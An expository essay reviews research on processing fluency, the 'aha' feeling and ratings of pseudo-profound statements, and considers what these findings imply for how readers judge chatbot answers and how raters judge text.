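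Reversed parallel phrasing seems to have a similar effect. "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get" repeats its key words in reverse order, a figure that rhetoricians call antimetabole, a form of chiasmus. Psychologists compared such lines with near-paraphrases, such as "Success is getting what you wish. Happiness is wanting what you receive." In three out of four experiments, people judged the reversed versions more accurate. They also read them faster, and that speed predicted how accurate they thought them. The paraphrase about success scored lower even though it shares another attraction of the original, that a reader can agree with it without deciding what happiness is.

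The evidence on print is weaker. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 students judged whether statements placing a city in a country were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which did not. The students were more likely to judge the clearly visible statements true. Colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, and the students had not seen the statements before, so the effect seemed to come purely from ease of reading.

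Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, could not reproduce a later version of the finding, in which statements seem true because easy print comes as a surprise after a run of hard print. In two online studies, neither the contrast of the print nor a sudden change in contrast affected truth ratings, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster. After combining their results with published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

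Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) may have found part of the reason. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, they varied repetition and visual contrast in the same experiment. They repeated only the content of statements, so that the look of the repeated statements would not become familiar. A participant who had read "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" would later read "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Repeated content had more effect on ratings of truth, and visual contrast had more effect on ratings of how attractive the statement looked. People seem to use the kind of ease that fits the question. If so, a clear typeface will do little to make a chatbot's answer believable, and familiar ideas in familiar combinations will do more.

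Making text harder to read may not make readers more careful. Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems better in a difficult font, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* describes that result as hard to replicate. The evidence that hard-to-read type improves memory is also weak. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* reports that several teams found no benefit over ordinary type from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to improve memory by using slanted letters with gaps in them.

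### When fluency is a good guide

So far fluency has looked like a source of error, partly because psychologists design experiments to separate it from truth. Jiang and colleagues argue, as Reber and Unkelbach have at length, that a coherent, logically valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. A reader who trusts the coherent argument more because it reads easily is then responding to a real difference between the two. Similarly, someone may struggle with a proof because a step is missing.

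How good a guide fluency is depends on how often true and false statements read easily, and this is harder to establish than it sounds. Five experiments with 712 participants tested whether people find true information easier to process. They did when they knew which statements were true. When they did not know, true statements were no easier to read than false ones. This suggests that fluency follows what people already believe, which makes it a useful cue for someone whose beliefs are mostly right and a poor one in an unfamiliar subject. (The experiments used short statements and sums, so they leave open whether readers can feel the coherence of a long argument.)

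A made-up example shows how much a modest cue can be worth. Suppose a reader meets 100 statements, half of them true. Of the true ones, 70% read fluently, and of the false ones, 50% do. That makes 35 fluent true statements and 25 fluent false ones, so the chance that a fluent statement is true is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.35}{0.60} \approx 0.58$$

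In this example, knowing that a statement is fluent raises the probability that it is true from 50% to about 58%. Knowing that it is awkward is more informative, since only 15 of the 40 awkward statements are true, or about 38%. A reader who accepts every fluent statement and rejects every awkward one will judge 60 of the 100 correctly, compared with an average of 50 by guessing.

Now suppose a writing system rewrites all 100 statements so that each reads fluently. Half of the fluent statements are true and half are false, so fluency no longer helps the reader tell them apart. If he keeps the old habit, he will give each statement a 58% chance of being true, accept all of them, and be right about 50. The system has added no false statements, but it has removed the awkwardness that used to mark some of them. A less thorough system has nearly the same effect. If it makes 95% of true statements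 and 90% of false ones fluent, a fluent statement has a 51% chance of being true.

Some evidence suggests that the habit might fade. Fluency is relative, and Stump and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues in which repetition raised truth ratings only when people saw repeated and new statements mixed together. Someone who read only smooth prose might stop noticing that it was smooth. Ye and colleagues found only five effects from experiments in which each person saw all repeated or all new statements, too few to settle the matter. In any case, preference training usually has a rater compare two answers to the same question, and one will often be a little easier to read.

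People can also learn to interpret ease of reading differently. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Unkelbach trained participants on statements where high contrast went with falsehood and low contrast with truth. The participants then judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones, the opposite of the usual effect. But when Silva and colleagues later varied contrast and repetition together, participants reversed only how they interpreted contrast and still treated repetition as a sign of truth. Both experiments included a training phase that paired the cue with the answer, whereas a person reading a chatbot's advice on sleep or marriage seldom finds out which parts were true.

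Better information can reduce the role of fluency. In the first experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants who knew whether a claim came from an expert or a layperson relied on that and ignored pictures meant to make the claim easier to process. But a reader who gets every answer from the same chatbot cannot use the source to tell good answers from bad ones.

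### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of an AI system's answers affects readers' trust in them. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions from a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and a version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions. Each model then explained its answers. The researchers chose questions ranging from ones that were easy for the model to ones where it had very low confidence, so the models were right only about 50% to 63% of the time. Participants, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects, read each explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

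With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

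In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long explanations had a median of 115, 64 or 95 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 34 or 24. The briefest replies had about nine words and gave no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. But longer explanations did not help them tell which answers were right. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers found moderate evidence of no effect.

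Fluency probably doesn't explain this effect, because a hundred words take more effort to read than nine. A likelier reason is that an explanation is normally a sign of knowledge. People who don't know why an answer is right usually find it hard to write a paragraph about it. In these experiments, though, the model wrote an explanation for whichever answer it had chosen, right or wrong. Explanations were therefore equally available for true and false claims, like fluency in the example of the 100 statements, but readers still relied on them. The same habit in raters may help explain why reward models favour long answers.

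Readers trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and "somewhat sure" less than "sure". In a simulation using ratings they had already collected, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models, though their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The result suggests that readers can use a cue in the wording when someone has made sure that the cue is informative.

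These models are old, and the questions were deliberately hard for them. If a newer model got 95% of the same questions right, high confidence in its answers would be nearly justified, but a reader who judged by the length of the explanation still couldn't tell which 5% were wrong.

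## The "aha" feeling and how it attaches to false claims

An "aha" is harder to miss than ease of reading, and it makes people much surer of an idea. Famous discoveries are poor evidence that this confidence is justified. The psychologist Carola Salvi points out in Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that people tend to report the insights that worked and neglect the ones that did not. To find out how often the feeling is right, researchers have to count the wrong answers too.

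### How often the feeling is right

Many of these experiments use a word puzzle called the compound remote associates task, in which the solver sees three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and looks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues gave people 15 seconds to solve each short problem and had them say whether each answer had come by insight or by analysis. According to Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis*, insight answers were right 93.7% of the time and analytic answers 78.3%. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* notes that the advantage also appeared with anagrams, picture puzzles and fragmented line drawings, and that other researchers found it with magic tricks.

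Salvi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the answers arrive. An insight comes complete or not at all, so a solver without one at the deadline leaves a blank, while a solver working through candidates usually has a partial answer and may guess. The errors fit this explanation, since the ratio of wrong answers to timeouts was higher for analysis than for insight. Some of insight's advantage may therefore come from rushed guesses that lower the score for analysis. With an hour per problem instead of 15 seconds, analysis might well be as accurate.

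*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports the same pattern in more than 400 people. On remote associates problems, 63% of insight answers were right, compared with 38% of analytic ones. On a second task, TriBond, the figures were 38% and 19%, so insight answers were twice as likely to be right, but most were still wrong.

Danek and Salvi (2020), in *Moment of truth*, argue that evidence of this kind supports Archimedes in shouting "Eureka!" before he had checked anything. Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues, in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, reply that researchers designed many of these puzzles to produce an "aha" when solved correctly, so a link between the feeling and the right answer is expected. They think it is too early to call accuracy a characteristic of insight, just as nobody would call safety a characteristic of cars without knowing the context. This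 objection applies less to *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, which found the link even on problems not designed to produce insight. But its results do not show whether solving by insight leads to better answers or the feeling just tends to accompany correct ones.

### A shortcut for choosing among ideas

People have more ideas than they can check. *The Phenomenology of Truth* (Laukkonen, 2018) proposes that they use the feeling of insight to decide which ones to trust, a shortcut it calls the Eureka heuristic. Much of the thinking behind an idea happens outside awareness, so people cannot review the steps, and according to the theory the feeling substitutes for that review. The feeling is stronger when the new idea fits what the person already knows, and people act on it much as they act on hunger without knowing their blood sugar. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants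 squeezed a device to register an "aha" as it happened. The harder they squeezed, the more likely their answer was to be correct.

If this is how the feeling works, it can only be as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Someone with false beliefs will get an "aha" from ideas that fit those beliefs. The mathematician John Nash, who suffered from delusions, once explained why he believed that aliens had recruited him to save the world. He said that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did".

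Another account is that people keep a rough running estimate of how they are doing on a problem, and feel an "aha" when they suddenly do better than they expected. *Insight in the Conspiracist's Mind* (Van de Cruys, Bervoets and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with jumbled words in which solving faster than expected made the "aha" stronger. Two large preregistered experiments in *aha moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (2026) support a similar link. Both accounts could be true, but if this one is, the strength of an "aha" depends partly on how hard the problem looked beforehand, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

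All of this evidence comes from problems with one right answer. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) compared such problems with open-ended ones. In the study, 100 people solved remote associates word puzzles and thought up unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. They rated the strength of each insight from 0 to 10, and two independent judges scored the uses for creativity. On the word puzzles, the strength of the insight had an average correlation of 0.59 with the correctness of the answer. On the unusual uses, its correlation with the judges' scores was only 0.16. When a participant's insight was one point stronger, they rated their idea 0.27 points more creative on a five-point scale, while the judges rated it only 0.08 points more creative.

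The judges' averaged scores were consistent enough that noise cannot explain much of this gap, although two judges can agree and still be wrong about what is creative. McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who noted their most creative idea each evening for two weeks and rated it on a seven-point scale. Six months later they rated the ideas again. The writers' ratings of their "aha" ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while their ratings of their other ideas rose from 3.95 to 4.33. The physicists' ratings of their "aha" ideas rose from 3.98 to 4.45. Nobody else judged the ideas, so the writers may have been right the first time and merely grown tired of them.

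Asking a chatbot how to live with a difficult brother is more like thinking of uses for a brick than finding the word "cheese", because the question has no single correct answer. For such open-ended questions, felt insight seems to be a weak guide to the quality of an answer, even when people think of the answers themselves.

### An "aha" that spills over

The feeling can also attach itself to the wrong thing. In a preregistered experiment with 300 participants, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, put scrambled words into general-knowledge statements. One item looked roughly like this:

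> kgraaoosn keep growing until they die

Participants saw statements containing an anagram, such as a scrambled "kangaroos" as the first word, and judged how likely each statement was to be true. They gave higher truth ratings to statements whose anagram they had solved, even when the statements were false. The effect was largest, at 0.629 standard deviations, when they also reported an "aha".

Someone who correctly unscrambles "kangaroos" has had a real insight about the word. They would be mistaken to treat the feeling of insight as evidence for the sentence that contains the word, since solving an anagram provides no information about how marsupials grow.

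In their 2022 experiments on worldviews, Laukkonen and colleagues used claims that nobody can look up. Participants saw, for example, "Free will is a powerful ____" above the letters "oinliusl" and had 15 seconds to type the missing word. The next page showed the completed claim, "Free will is a powerful illusion". Participants rated its truth from 1 to 12, then said whether they had experienced an "aha".

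The researchers recruited two samples of 1,500 people, using the second to check the first. Claims with an "aha" averaged 7.21 in the first sample and 7.34 in the second, while claims without one averaged 6.35 and 6.52. The same gap appeared when the researchers counted only solved anagrams. These effects are about 0.23 to 0.25 standard deviations, much smaller than in the experiment on facts.

People who solved anagrams also gave higher ratings than people who read the complete claims, but this comparison is less secure because the people kept in the analysis may have differed from those excluded. The researchers excluded anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who had an "aha" on none or all of them. Nearly everyone excluded was in the anagram group, which left it with 443 people in the first sample, compared with 807 in the other group.

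Another experiment addressed this problem and also tested whether the claim and the "aha" must coincide. The researchers recruited 1,564 people and analysed results from 676. This time everyone solved anagrams, with hints, but at different points.

| What participants did | Average truth rating (1 to 12) |
|---|---|
| Solved the anagram inside the claim, then rated the claim | 6.94 |
| Solved the anagram alone, waited ten seconds, then rated the claim | 5.98 |
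| Rated a claim, then solved an anagram from a different claim | 5.97 |
| Rated all the claims, then solved all the anagrams | 5.90 |

When the anagram was part of the claim, claims with an "aha" scored 7.54 and claims without one scored 6.60. After a ten-second delay, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the feeling has to occur together with the claim to make the claim seem more credible. They also argue that processing fluency cannot explain the result, because a scrambled word makes a sentence harder to read.

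Their evidence that the feeling itself raises truth ratings is weaker than it looks. The researchers could decide who got an anagram, but not who got an "aha". Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion will probably guess "illusion" sooner, with a stronger "aha", and then rate the claim as true because they already believed it. The belief would then be causing both the "aha" and the rating. The delay does not rule this out. Participants in that group solved the word before they saw the claim, so their opinion about free will could not help them, and the link between "aha" and truth ratings would disappear under either explanation. The researchers did check that the most believable claims produced no more "aha" moments than the least believable ones, but that does not compare people who disagree about the same claim.

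The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so prior belief cannot easily explain why the first group in the table rated the claims about one point higher overall. Solving the puzzle inside the claim made the claim more convincing, perhaps because of the "aha" or because people trust a sentence more when they have finished it themselves.

### Producing false insights on demand

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to produce an "aha" for a wrong answer. Participants first studied ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", supposedly for a memory test. They then solved four anagrams, one of which was designed to suggest a wrong answer related to the list. In a made-up example, many people who had just studied a list about gardens would immediately see "gardener" in the letters GANDENER. The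 correct answer is "endanger", because "gardener" needs two Rs and the letters include only one.

In the first experiment, 150 students gave a wrong answer with an "aha" on 37% of the trap anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the other kinds. The second experiment, with 150 people online, tested separately the effects of the word list and of the letters' resemblance to the wrong word. The rate of false insights was 24% when the list suggested the wrong word and the letters resembled it, 12% with the list alone, 7% with the resemblance alone, and 9% with neither. Having the wrong word in mind made little difference unless the letters then seemed to confirm it, and the resemblance made little difference on its own.

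The false insights felt slightly weaker than the true ones, averaging 5.81 against 6.12 on a ten-point scale in the first experiment and 5.43 against 6.06 in the second. Danek and Wiley had found a similar difference with magic tricks. Researchers can detect a gap this small by averaging over many trials, but a person can't tell from the strength of a single "aha" whether the insight is true.

These rates don't measure how common false insights are in ordinary life, because the researchers chose the words to mislead. Grimmer and colleagues also could not establish how people reached the wrong answer. It may have just come to mind, or some participants may have worked out that answers tended to match the list and looked for one that did. The researchers favour the first explanation because "aha" moments usually follow unconscious thinking.

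*The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 255 participants that tested whether warnings reduce false insights. A simple warning made no difference. A detailed explanation of how the task would deceive participants reduced false insights a little, compared with no warning. General warnings also do little against the illusory truth effect. A person reading an essay or a chatbot's answer will rarely get a detailed account of how the text might mislead them.

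### From anagrams to prose

A writer does not need scrambled letters to set a puzzle. Take this made-up passage:

> Why do we say "breakfast"? Because it breaks the fast we have kept since dinner. The body still feels that fast, which is why skipping breakfast slows your metabolism for the rest of the day.

The first two sentences pose a small riddle and solve it correctly. The third makes a medical claim, and the history of a word is no evidence for it. If the "aha" from solving an anagram can make the sentence around it seem truer, the "aha" from the riddle might do the same for the claim about metabolism. Webb and colleagues similarly suggest that a speech might seem truer if a charismatic speaker scatters moments of insight through it.

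Nobody seems to have tested this with continuous prose. A fair test would give some readers the riddle and others the same fact stated flatly, then ask both groups about metabolism. Van de Cruys and colleagues note that researchers have not yet examined how far the effect reaches in time or space. The worldview experiment suggests it does not reach far. Someone reading 240 words a minute covers 40 words in ten seconds, so the unsupported claim would probably have to come within a sentence or two of the riddle's answer. An essay can easily place the two that close together, but an "aha" on the first page is unlikely to make the last page more believable in this way.

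A more basic objection to applying these experiments to prose is that participants solved the anagrams themselves, whereas an essay supplies the answer. Van de Cruys and colleagues give reasons to think this matters. People remember things better when they have worked them out, and they tend to discount other people's opinions in favour of their own. In one set of experiments, people who searched the internet for an explanation became more overconfident than people who received the same information without searching. Van de Cruys and colleagues think this helps explain the appeal of the QAnon conspiracy theory, whose followers were recruited with cryptic clues and told to do their own research. Their paper proposes a theory without testing it, but if they are right, people should be less persuaded by an answer they read than by one they found themselves.

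Still, being told an answer can produce some of the same effects. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Topolinski and Reber in which people saw a problem and then, after a varying delay, its solution. They judged solutions that appeared sooner to be truer, though they had not found them themselves. The worldview experiments suggest the same. Laukkonen and colleagues report that, in the first sample, people had an "aha" on 36% of the anagrams, but both solved the anagram and had an "aha" on only 23%. More than a third of the "aha" moments therefore came on anagrams that people had failed to solve. Some people must have typed a wrong word, but others presumably had the "aha" when the next page showed them the right one.

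The line between solving a problem and being told the answer is also less sharp than it sounds. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, participants solved problems after receiving hints they could not report seeing. With a true hint, the odds that they would describe a correct solution as an insight were nearly twice as high as without one. They had been helped, but they experienced the solution as their own discovery. An essayist may create the same experience by planting the pieces of a conclusion two paragraphs early and letting readers put them together just before the essay states it.

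Readers can also have an "aha" without solving an anagram. Psychologists have long used sentences such as "The breakfast was excellent because the thread was sticky", which makes no sense until the reader thinks of a spider's web. This "aha" is a feeling of having understood the sentence, and nobody has established whether it also makes people believe the next one.

Conversation with an AI system falls somewhere between solving a problem and being told the answer, since the user asks the question, supplies the details and decides what to follow up. Research on "aha" moments in these conversations has only begun. *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (Vasilaki, 2025) sets out testable proposals about how such exchanges lead a person to an insight. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports on 20 programmers who each did two tasks with an AI assistant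 and two without. Every five minutes a pop-up asked whether they had had an "aha" moment, and the researchers used the replies to check the creative moments they saw in the recordings. The programmers had significantly fewer of these moments when they used the assistant, but their code worked better. This supports the view that people feel less insight when something else does the solving, and it shows that less insight can accompany a better result.

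Interpretation may be different, because the subject is the user's own life. In *Ratings of insight following dream interpretation by ChatGPT*, Blagrove, Roklicer and colleagues (2026) had 30 people give ChatGPT a recent dream, an account of what had been happening in their lives, and their associations with the dream's contents. Participants rated the interpretations as thorough and as moderately or very accurate, and said they had gained personal insight. They scored lower on the main insight scale than participants in earlier studies of discussion groups and therapists, but on some single questions, such as whether they had learned what the dream meant, ChatGPT did about as well as the groups. There is no way to check whether a dream interpretation is correct, so a participant who learned something real about a quarrel with her sister would have given the same ratings as one who only felt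 that she had.

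## Vague statements that people rate as profound

A personal interpretation can feel accurate because it would fit almost anyone. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in an introductory class a personality sketch, supposedly based on a questionnaire they had filled in a week earlier. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most or all of them from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Every student accepted at least eight of the 13.

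Forer's statements had meaning, and most people do want to be liked. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) instead had people rate sentences that a computer had put together at random.

### Sentences without an author

The sentences came from two websites. One takes words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, who writes popular books on alternative medicine and spirituality, and shuffles them into grammatical sentences. The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, does the same with words its author chose because they sound profound. Typical results are "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The grammar matters because readers take a well-formed sentence as an attempt to tell them something, while similar words in no order would look like a mistake.

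In Study 1, 280 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated how profound ten of these pseudo-profound statements were. They were told to think about what each statement might mean before rating it, and "profound" was defined as "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance". The scale was 1 (not at all profound), 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly), 4 (definitely) and 5 (very). A person's average rating is their bullshit receptivity.

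The researchers dropped one student who had skipped many questions. The other 279 gave an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 18% of them averaged below 2, and 27% averaged above 3. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that the students largely failed to notice that the statements were empty. This may be a little harsh, because the instructions implied that there was a meaning to find, and four of the five options described a statement as at least somewhat profound. Students who were puzzled by the statements could have averaged 2 by choosing "somewhat" every time out of politeness.

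Students who did better on a verbal ability test rated the statements less profound (a correlation of −0.37). So did those who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test (−0.33), a set of word problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Religious students gave higher ratings (0.27), as did students who took sentences such as "A rock lives for a long time" more literally (0.31). Even verbal ability, which had the strongest correlation, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in students' ratings, so it would be a poor predictor of who will find an empty sentence profound.

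### Tweets, sayings and plain facts

Three further studies, with Americans recruited online, added other kinds of sentence for comparison.

| Average profundity rating (1 to 5) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 2.6 | 2.46 | 2.72 (with tweets) | 2.29 |
| Chopra's tweets | | 2.77 | | |
| Motivational quotations | | | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Mundane statements | | | 1.44 | |

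Study 2 used ten of Chopra's real tweets, such as "Nature is a self-regulating ecosystem of awareness". The researchers picked tweets that seemed vague, so they don't represent his writing overall. The 187 participants rated the tweets slightly higher than the random sentences, but people who rated one set highly usually rated the other highly too (r = 0.88). Participants who knew of Chopra rated both lower, perhaps because they recognized the style and had already made up their minds about it.

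In Study 3, 114 people also rated motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The mundane statements got low ratings, which shows that people were not calling everything profound. But 22 of the 114 rated the mundane statements unusually high, and they also rated the random sentences higher than the other participants did.

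In Study 3, people who reasoned better rated the vague sentences lower, but the researchers detected no such difference for the quotations. This suggests that better reasoners noticed something about the vague sentences and weren't just stricter in general. The results of Study 4, which had about 230 people, were less clear because better reasoners also rated the quotations slightly lower.

### Telling insights apart from empty sentences

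People may rate an empty sentence as profound because they can't distinguish it from a meaningful one (poor sensitivity) or because they rate sentences highly in general (response bias). The same two causes can lead people to rate a false sentence as true. To separate the two, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for the vague sentences from their average for the quotations. In Study 3, better reasoners tended to show a larger difference (a correlation of 0.23). In Study 4, the correlation was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance, though it was 0.19 among people who had not heard of Chopra.

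In *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues (2018) attribute some of this inconsistency to the lopsided scale. Someone who rates the random sentences 2 and the quotations 5 gets a difference of 3, while someone who rates the random sentences 1 and the quotations 2 gets a difference of only 1, even though the second person was right to find no depth in the random sentences. Bainbridge and colleagues instead asked people whether they agreed that each statement was profound, with two options for agreeing and two for disagreeing. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study how well people pick out faint sounds from noise.

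The method needs two proportions. The hit rate $H$ is the share of real insights that a rater calls profound, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of empty sentences that the same rater calls profound. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1. A rater who calls real and empty sentences profound equally often has a $d'$ of 0. Response bias is the average of $z(H)$ and $z(F)$, and is higher for raters who call sentences profound more readily.

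Suppose a rater calls 80% of real insights and 40% of empty sentences profound. An editor then polishes every sentence without changing its meaning, and the same rater reads the new versions.

| | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| Real insights called profound | 80% | 90% |
| Empty sentences called profound | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.10 | 1.28 − 0.25 ≈ 1.03 |
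| Response bias | 0.29 | 0.77 |

With 100 sentences of each kind, the number the rater approved rose by a quarter, from 120 to 150. The rater is no better at telling the two kinds apart, and the share of approved sentences that contain a real insight fell from 67% to 60%, so the rise in approval doesn't mean the writing improved. We can't tell from these numbers whether the sentences became more seductive or the rater became more lenient, because either would appear as a change in response bias. We know the answer here only because the editor changed the text.

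In preference training, raters usually choose between two answers, which removes some of the problem because the comparison cancels out a rater's general generosity. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a rater choosing between a real insight and an empty sentence would pick the insight about 78% of the time before polishing and 77% after both were polished. If the editor polished only the empty sentence, the figure would fall to about 66%, because a comparison does not cancel out polish that only one answer has.

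The raters in Bainbridge and colleagues' studies did worse than this imaginary rater. In the first study, 140 Australian students called 84% of the quotations and 61% of the random sentences profound, with an average $d'$ of 0.73. In the second, 157 students in Canada called 77% and 62% profound, with an average $d'$ of 0.44. The high ratings for random sentences therefore don't depend on a lopsided scale. Students who scored better on reasoning tests had higher sensitivity in three of four comparisons, and their response bias didn't differ detectably in any of the four.

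Researchers still have to decide which sentences count as real insights. In these studies they were mostly motivational quotations from the internet, and a reader who rates the one about the wet person as trite loses points. The quotations also use plain words, while the random sentences are full of words like "infinite" and "transcends". A rater could score well just by distrusting that vocabulary, but this wouldn't help with an empty sentence in plain words, such as "The night finishes your sentence". Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would be better if the two sets matched more closely.

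### Who gives high ratings

*Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems* (Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 451 articles and reports 12 meta-analyses of those that qualified. Receptivity to bullshit was higher among people with religious or paranormal beliefs, a conspiracy mentality or more faith in their intuition, and lower among people who did well on tests of cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability. This broadly confirms the pattern from 2015. People with high receptivity also gave higher ratings to motivational quotations and mundane statements, so a receptivity score partly measures how highly someone rates sentences in general.

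A habit of seeing patterns that are not there may also lead people to rate vague statements as profound. In *Finding meaning in the clouds*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019) showed 201 people random sequences of coin flips and asked how random or determined each looked. Those who saw the sequences as more determined rated pseudo-profound statements as more profound (a correlation of 0.35). The link with their ratings of motivational quotations was weaker (0.17). In another experiment, people who saw patterns in structured art that did contain them gave the pseudo-profound statements slightly lower ratings. Walker and colleagues suggest that receptivity to such statements is partly a side effect of looking for connections, which is generally useful.

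People who are bad at spotting empty sentences may not know it. In two studies, Čavojová, Šrol and Brezina asked 596 and 433 Slovak adults to judge whether statements were "profound" or "not profound", and then to estimate how well they and other people had done. Dolan (2025) reports in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* that the worst detectors overestimated their scores and thought they had done better than others, while the best detectors underestimated their scores. People with higher self-esteem estimated their own scores higher but were no more accurate.

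Some of this pattern would appear even if nobody had a blind spot. If everyone guessed that they got 14 out of 20 right, those who got 9 would count as overconfident and those who got 18 as too modest. Still, a company that chose its raters by asking how good they were at spotting empty text would learn little from the answers.

### Fake physics and titles for paintings

Scientific vocabulary can impress people, just as spiritual vocabulary can. In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) replaced the central words of physical laws with random words from a physics glossary. One of the fake laws refers to "magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". About 900 people rated how truthful these and some real laws were, from 1 to 5. They rated the real laws only slightly higher, at 3.01 on average compared with 2.75 for the fake ones.

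People who rated the fake laws highly tended to rate the real ones highly too (a correlation of 0.62), which suggests that many were responding to how much the statements sounded like physics. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the real laws may have been too hard for participants to judge. Across their three studies, with 1,948 people, ratings of the fake laws correlated at 0.60 with ratings of the pseudo-profound statements. The researchers had expected no correlation or a negative one, because they thought admirers of science and admirers of mystical language would be different people. In one study they also measured how readily people agree with any survey question. This tendency correlated only weakly with both kinds of rating, and adjusting for it hardly changed the other results.

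All these studies compare people with one another. *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2019) instead tested how adding impressive wording to something affects people's judgments of it. Students rated how profound they found abstract pictures. Some pictures had titles such as "The Deaf Echo", which a program generated at random from words common in the art world. Others had mundane titles, such as "Canvas 8", or no title.

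| Average profundity rating (1 to 5) | Random title | Mundane title | No title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated pictures, 218 students | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Computer-generated pictures, 200 students | 2.34 | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| Works from the Museum of Modern Art, the same 200 students | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

Because the titles were assigned to pictures at random, they must have caused the difference of about 0.3 points. Mundane titles made almost no difference. The pictures still mattered, as an untitled work by an artist (2.76) outscored a computer-generated picture with an impressive title (2.34). Students may also have been partly rating the titles, which they found fairly profound on their own. They were told to rate only the picture, but that is hard to do when the two appear together.

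Turpin and colleagues propose that empty but impressive language is an easy way to gain prestige wherever success depends on impressing people. It might help an artist, or a scientist whose readers cannot check the work, but not a sprinter, whose results are timed. The experiments are consistent with this theory, though they measured only ratings, not success.

The effect may be much smaller outside the laboratory. In a field study (Borkowska, 2024), 107 visitors to exhibitions by four artists received booklets describing the paintings in simplified, neutral or deliberately empty language. The descriptions explained less than 1% of the variation in how visitors judged the paintings' quality or price. The visitors were looking at real paintings they had chosen to see, so they had more information to judge by than students rating 142 abstract images in a row. They also read descriptions instead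 of titles, so the two results do not directly conflict.

### Could a random sentence be profound?

In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Dalton (2016) objects that Pennycook and colleagues declared the sentences empty because of where they came from, without asking what readers got from them. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than ten years. She found it interesting and kept thinking about it after he told her a computer had written it. Dalton interprets "phenomena" in the Buddhist sense, as the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and suggests that contemplating wholeness can quiet them.

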